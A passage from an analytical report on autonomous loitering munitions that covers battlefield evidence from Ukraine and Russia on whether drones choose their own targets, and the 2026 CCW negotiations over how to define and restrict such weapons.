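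The Iranian-designed Shahed-136, Russia's most widely reported attack drone, has no operator steering it to the target. In 2022 it flew to preset coordinates and could not hit moving targets. Bode and Watts leave it out of their catalogue because it was not designed to loiter. On 17 October 2022, Shaheds struck an apartment building in Kyiv and killed three people. Such a drone can kill without an operator in the loop and still not be an autonomous weapon, because people chose where it would hit.

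Ukraine relied at first on foreign loitering munitions. By July 2022 the United States had promised 700 Switchblade 300s and ten of the larger Switchblade 600s, which carry an anti-armour warhead. In May 2022 Ukraine released footage of what was apparently its first Switchblade 300 strike, on a Russian position. It also received the American Phoenix Ghost, which can fly for up to six hours and has reportedly hit mortar positions and armoured vehicles. The Switchblade's maker says an operator must confirm the target. Hambling has suggested that the operator of a later version might do little more than confirm a target the weapon had found.

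In October 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Saker Scout quadcopter had attacked vehicles without human oversight, on a small scale. The only evidence was the company's own statement. The Scout carries bombs, so it is not strictly a loitering munition. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* reported in November 2024 that drones in Ukraine could target people by themselves but that humans were still directing them to do so.

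### Software for the final approach

Since then, software that takes over at the end of an attack has become common. An operator picks a target, and the drone can finish its dive even if it loses the radio link. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, dates large-scale use of this software to 2025 for Ukraine's short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for medium-range fixed-wing drones. If the operator chose the target before the software took over, the weapon is semi-autonomous.

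It is not always clear that the operator chose the target. A Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes a switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, during which software also identifies military equipment in the video. The software could be finding the operator's target again or finding a new one.

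The best recent figure is for the Hornet, a loitering munition from the American company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, quotes a defence source who said on 2 September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. By comparison, Army Technology (2026) reports that Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, an average of about 205,000 a quarter. Neither figure measures the share of all Ukrainian drones that can finish an attack without an operator.

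The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" also doesn't show who chose the targets. A Janes reference book says the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, says that Hornets and similar drones home in on their targets "semi-autonomously". It also cites analysts' assessment that drones of this range made 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. That figure can't be used to calculate a success rate for the Hornet, because it covers other drones and a different period.

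Russian officials have described Ukraine's drones in similarly loose terms. A security source told the state news agency Tass in September 2026 that most drones striking Russia flew autonomously, though some of those aimed at valuable targets were still under active control. By this the source meant that the drones followed pre-programmed routes, which people choose. The same month, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, said that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

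### Reports of drones choosing targets

A few reports from Ukraine describe greater autonomy. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described groups of Ukrainian drones that coordinated their own attacks, deciding when and how to strike. People may still have chosen the targets.

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. If the account is accurate, the drones chose their own targets within an area selected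 by people, as the Harpy does, although the Harpy attacks only radars.

The evidence is thin, though. Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted. Operators inferred the deaths afterwards, when they flew piloted drones over the area and judged that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

There is more physical evidence for an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the Russian drones that attacked a petrol station there and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed the drones to fly to the station and that software then picked out a final target, such as a propane tank. The drones, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. They contained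 small Nvidia computers. The computer in the drone that killed the civilians was unencrypted, and investigators said its code showed what kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

The missing antennas are good evidence that no operator was guiding the drones at the end, but they don't show that the drones selected their own targets, because a weapon flying to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The case for target selection depends on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but outsiders have not checked. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS makes a more modest claim in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), calling the Nvidia chips the best proof that Russia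 is experimenting with AI. Nvidia says the chips have many uses.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The drone may not count as an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected a specific group of targets, and the tanks at one petrol station might be such a group. The published accounts also describe drones that flew to a site rather than waiting over it, so they may not have been loitering munitions. According to Tu.no, the drone crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three people, so the software did not choose them as targets, even if it had chosen a tank.

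Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza had seen no reports of deaths from those tests by late August.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The same aircraft can often fly either autonomously or under an operator's control. The Mini Harpy is sold with both modes, as the Kargu-2 was in 2018. From the ground, as UNIDIR puts it, "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." Video of a strike doesn't reliably show the difference either. Footage of a Hornet diving on a truck could be identical whether its operator picked the truck a minute earlier, approved a target that the software suggested, or did nothing at all.

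Wreckage only sometimes shows whether an operator approved the target. A drone with no antenna can't have had an operator approving its final target by radio, which is why the Zaporizhzhia evidence is stronger than anything the UN panel published about Libya. Most loitering munitions do have a radio link, and finding one in the wreckage shows only that an operator could have intervened. Recognition software shows what a weapon might have been able to do, but not whether its crew had switched that function on. UNIDIR warns that even taking a weapon apart will not always reveal its capabilities. To find out who chose a target, investigators would usually need the crew's orders and the record of what the operator saw and approved, and armed forces seldom release either.

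## Whether a treaty would cover loitering munitions, 2014 to 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts drafts the text and decides by consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block agreement. In September 2026 the group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers the Harpy. The description leaves out most other loitering munitions, provided that operators choose the targets, as the makers say they do. In November the convention's Review Conference failed to open treaty negotiations.

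### Broad and narrow definitions

States have a reason to reject a broad definition of autonomous weapons because it covers weapons they already own. A narrow definition meets less resistance but may cover only weapons that nobody has built. The British government, for example, once based its definition on human-level cognition, which would exclude the Harpy because it only compares a signal with a list.

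*The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) argued for a broad definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can independently select and engage targets using preprogrammed limits and the information it gathers. Crootof concluded that such weapons already existed, though almost everyone at the time thought they did not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also favours a broad definition. It stresses that the weapon strikes when sensor readings match a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance exactly what it will hit. A Harpy's list of radar frequencies is one such profile.

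By 2026 delegations were arguing mainly about which existing weapons to leave out of a treaty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript rather than an official record, covers the debate on 31 August. China wanted to exclude long-standing technologies and weapons that international law already regulated. Czechia was worried about air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. Norway saw no harm in including close-in defences, which it thought raised no particular concerns about human control. It argued that adding exceptions to a broad text later would be easier than widening a narrow one. That is sensible drafting advice, but states that own existing weapons would have to trust that the exceptions will follow.

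### Accepted practice and existing law

Bode and Watts argue that routine approval of whatever a sensor finds has lowered the accepted standard of human control. Their evidence is indirect, because their catalogue has no earlier measurements of how long operators spent assessing a target. They recommend binding rules that would require a person to assess each specific target directly and in real time, a requirement that would end the Harpy's advertised mode of use. The rules would also limit how long and over what area these weapons can search, keep machine learning out of their targeting functions, and prohibit autonomous attacks on people or in populated areas.

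Others think existing law is enough. Turkey told the experts that their text's references to control and human judgement set no standards beyond existing international humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that the United States did not support a ban. In a 2018 white paper, the US government argued that automated target recognition could make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. This may prove true of some weapons, but a treaty could still require states to show that their software has these benefits.

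Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, identifies a harder problem for the view that existing law is enough. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. An operator who picks one vehicle can check it before launch, but when people choose only a category of target, as with the Harpy, nobody knows which object to check until the weapon finds it. Sari concludes that people cannot fully meet this duty when they activate the weapon. Existing law still applies to a Harpy strike, but states dispute how much of the check they may leave to the machine, and a treaty could settle that.

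### From the December draft to paragraph 25

In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the experts provisionally described a system that could "identify and/or select, and engage a target". By December 2025 the draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered only weapons that did all three. Norway later called this change a big concession. The draft also said that a weapon still met the description if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, a government could have argued that programming the Harpy with radar frequencies counted as human targeting.

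A draft of 5 June 2026 changed the description to exclude a weapon when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway called the new text a marked step back.

Much of the debate on 31 August concerned the word "group". The ICRC feared that "group" might mean tanks in general, which would exempt a weapon that picked its own tank. Pakistan pointed out that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics, so with the exclusion the description could cover very little. Its main example of a weapon that had to stay covered was a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period. Pakistan did not name the Harpy, but the Harpy fits this example. Pakistan and Mexico would have preferred to drop the reference to groups and mention only specific targets.

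Brazil raised loitering munitions by name, contrasting them with fire-and-forget missiles, which operate for a relatively short time. It argued that a loitering munition sent after one specific target might search for hours or even days while conditions on the ground change. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported the change because it thought the existing wording left a loophole. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a shorter addition, "and the moment of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's meeting.

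Delegations also disagreed about lethality. Russia wanted the description to require that the weapon cause a person's death, and China wanted it to cover weapons designed to kill people. Israel, where IAI makes the Harpy, wanted to replace "can" with "designed to", and India, which has bought the Harpy, preferred that phrase too. Norway objected that a test based on design would in effect limit the text to weapons meant for use against people. Under China's wording, the owner of a radar-hunting weapon could easily have argued that the description didn't cover it.

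The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. It omitted a paragraph from the December version that told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. Austria expressed regret at the deletion, according to the United Nations transcript of that day's meeting. Armenia, against which Azerbaijan had used imported loitering munitions in 2020, would have liked the text to address transfers.

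The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. A United Nations transcript records the chair later confirming this to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, quotes the opening of the report's paragraph 25. It describes a system, made up of at least one weapon and the "technological components" that work with it, which can find, choose and attack a target, and kill in the process, without a human operator stepping in. The article warns that this wording may be too broad, because any sensor able to supply such a weapon with data might count as part of it.

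Before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood the paragraph. The automatic United Nations transcript shows two points that matter for loitering munitions:

- Coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing. The purpose for which someone designed it and its main function do not matter.
- A "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system is covered.

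The distinction between a formation and a class is close to the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It answers much of Pakistan's objection, although it rests on a chair's statement. The statement did not address timing, so it does not settle the case Brazil raised of a munition that searches for days for one chosen target.

Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, joined the consensus with reservations. It called paragraph 25 descriptive and said the report created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control. It also said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Turkey is not party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty to verify targets, and it did not accept that the report's mandatory wording reflected customary law binding on every state.

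### Four weapons under paragraph 25

As Pakistan and France stressed, paragraph 25 only sets out which weapons are covered, and other paragraphs contain the prohibitions and restrictions.

A Harpy is covered when used as IAI advertises, because its users then choose only a class of target. Its warhead can kill a radar's crew, and on the chair's reading that capability is enough to make the weapon lethal, though a government might argue that a weapon built to destroy antennas is not.

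**A Harop whose operator picks the target** is excluded, because a person chooses both the object on the video image and the moment of attack. This would be less certain if the Harop also had a radar-hunting mode, which public sources do not establish. The exclusion also seems to set no minimum for how much an operator must know, or how long they must spend, to "determine" a target. An operator who quickly accepts whatever the software suggests might therefore count as determining the target, and this is the kind of control that worries Bode and Watts most.

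The Mini Harpy can select its own target, so it meets the test of capability. But the exclusion depends on what people do in a particular attack, and in the supervised mode an operator approves the target. One way to reconcile the two is to cover the aircraft when states test it and review its legality, but exempt individual strikes in which an operator determines the target. The chair's emphasis on capability supports covering the aircraft during testing and legal review. A state that owned such weapons could still argue that they were exempt whenever it promised to use the supervised mode.

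If a drone loses its radio link while approaching a vehicle its operator chose, it is excluded as long as its software only keeps following that vehicle. France took the same view on 31 August, saying that a system with autonomy in only one part of targeting was not covered. The drone might be covered if its software could lose the chosen vehicle and attack another of the same type.

### The ICRC's two additions

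The ICRC accepted the experts' July draft as a basis for negotiations but thought it needed stronger limits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC doubts that such weapons could reliably spare civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers in realistic combat. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

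Its other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves. A tank remains a military object throughout a long search, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes.

The ICRC's list of such objectives includes military radars, missiles, tanks and warships, so the Harpy could remain in service for its advertised purpose. Although a Harpy strike may kill a radar's crew, the ban on targeting people would not apply either, because the weapon's target profile represents a radar. Its users would still have to make sure the profile did not match civilian radars and consider people near the antenna. The December draft also called for limits on the duration and area of autonomous operations, which could restrict a nine-hour search more than either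 of the ICRC's additions would.

A Mini Harpy searching for military radars on its own would be in the same position. Neither addition would cover the Harop or the drone with an operator-chosen target, because paragraph 25 excludes them. If an operator chose the bus that a Harop reportedly hit in 2016, the ICRC's rules would not have covered that strike. They would forbid the use of drones instructed to destroy everything they encounter, which Kokhanovskyy described near Bakhmut.

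The ICRC notes that earlier drafts included the limit to military objectives by nature. It cites two drafts, but the one from December 2025 used the looser phrase "military objects". The main changes that the chair listed on 3 September included neither of the ICRC's additions.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint of the conference.

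States then weakened the proposal to seek consensus. During the last night, they replaced "protocol" with "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

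Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames Russia and the United States. Løvold's account gives specific Russian objections but describes the American role only in general terms, and the final bargaining took place in private. Pakistan had told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on this decision. Ukraine, a heavy user of loitering munitions, had been more cautious in August, asking the experts to consider the realities of war and what states would accept.

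The 2027 meetings will therefore work on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Paragraph 25 is provisional, since it allows later changes and lets states include or exclude particular types of weapon. States could still exempt the Harpy, and any one state could block a text that did not exempt it.

### Restricting weapons already in service

A treaty can restrict weapons that armed forces already own. Most states, including many that had large stocks, have given up anti-personnel land mines by treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it.

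In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a 2022 study for CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examined past successes and failures in limiting weapons. They argue that the outcome depends partly on whether states want a limit, based on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people consider it. It also depends on whether the limit is feasible, including whether states can agree on a clear rule and trust one another to follow it.

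By these criteria, the Harpy attracts little pressure for a ban, since few people are horrified by an attack on a military radar. The ICRC's proposals would let its owners keep it, which should make the proposals easier to accept. Weapons that hunt people provoke much stronger objections, and few armed forces are known to have used them, so a ban would require armed forces to give up less. Drones that finish an attack on a target chosen by an operator would be the hardest to restrict, because Ukraine already uses self-guiding drones in large numbers and their military value is obvious.

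Compliance with any of these proposals would be difficult to check. A land-mine treaty can require states to destroy their stocks, and inspectors can count what remains. But a state that promised to use its Mini Harpies only under supervision would keep the same aircraft, and other governments would have to trust that it was supervising them.
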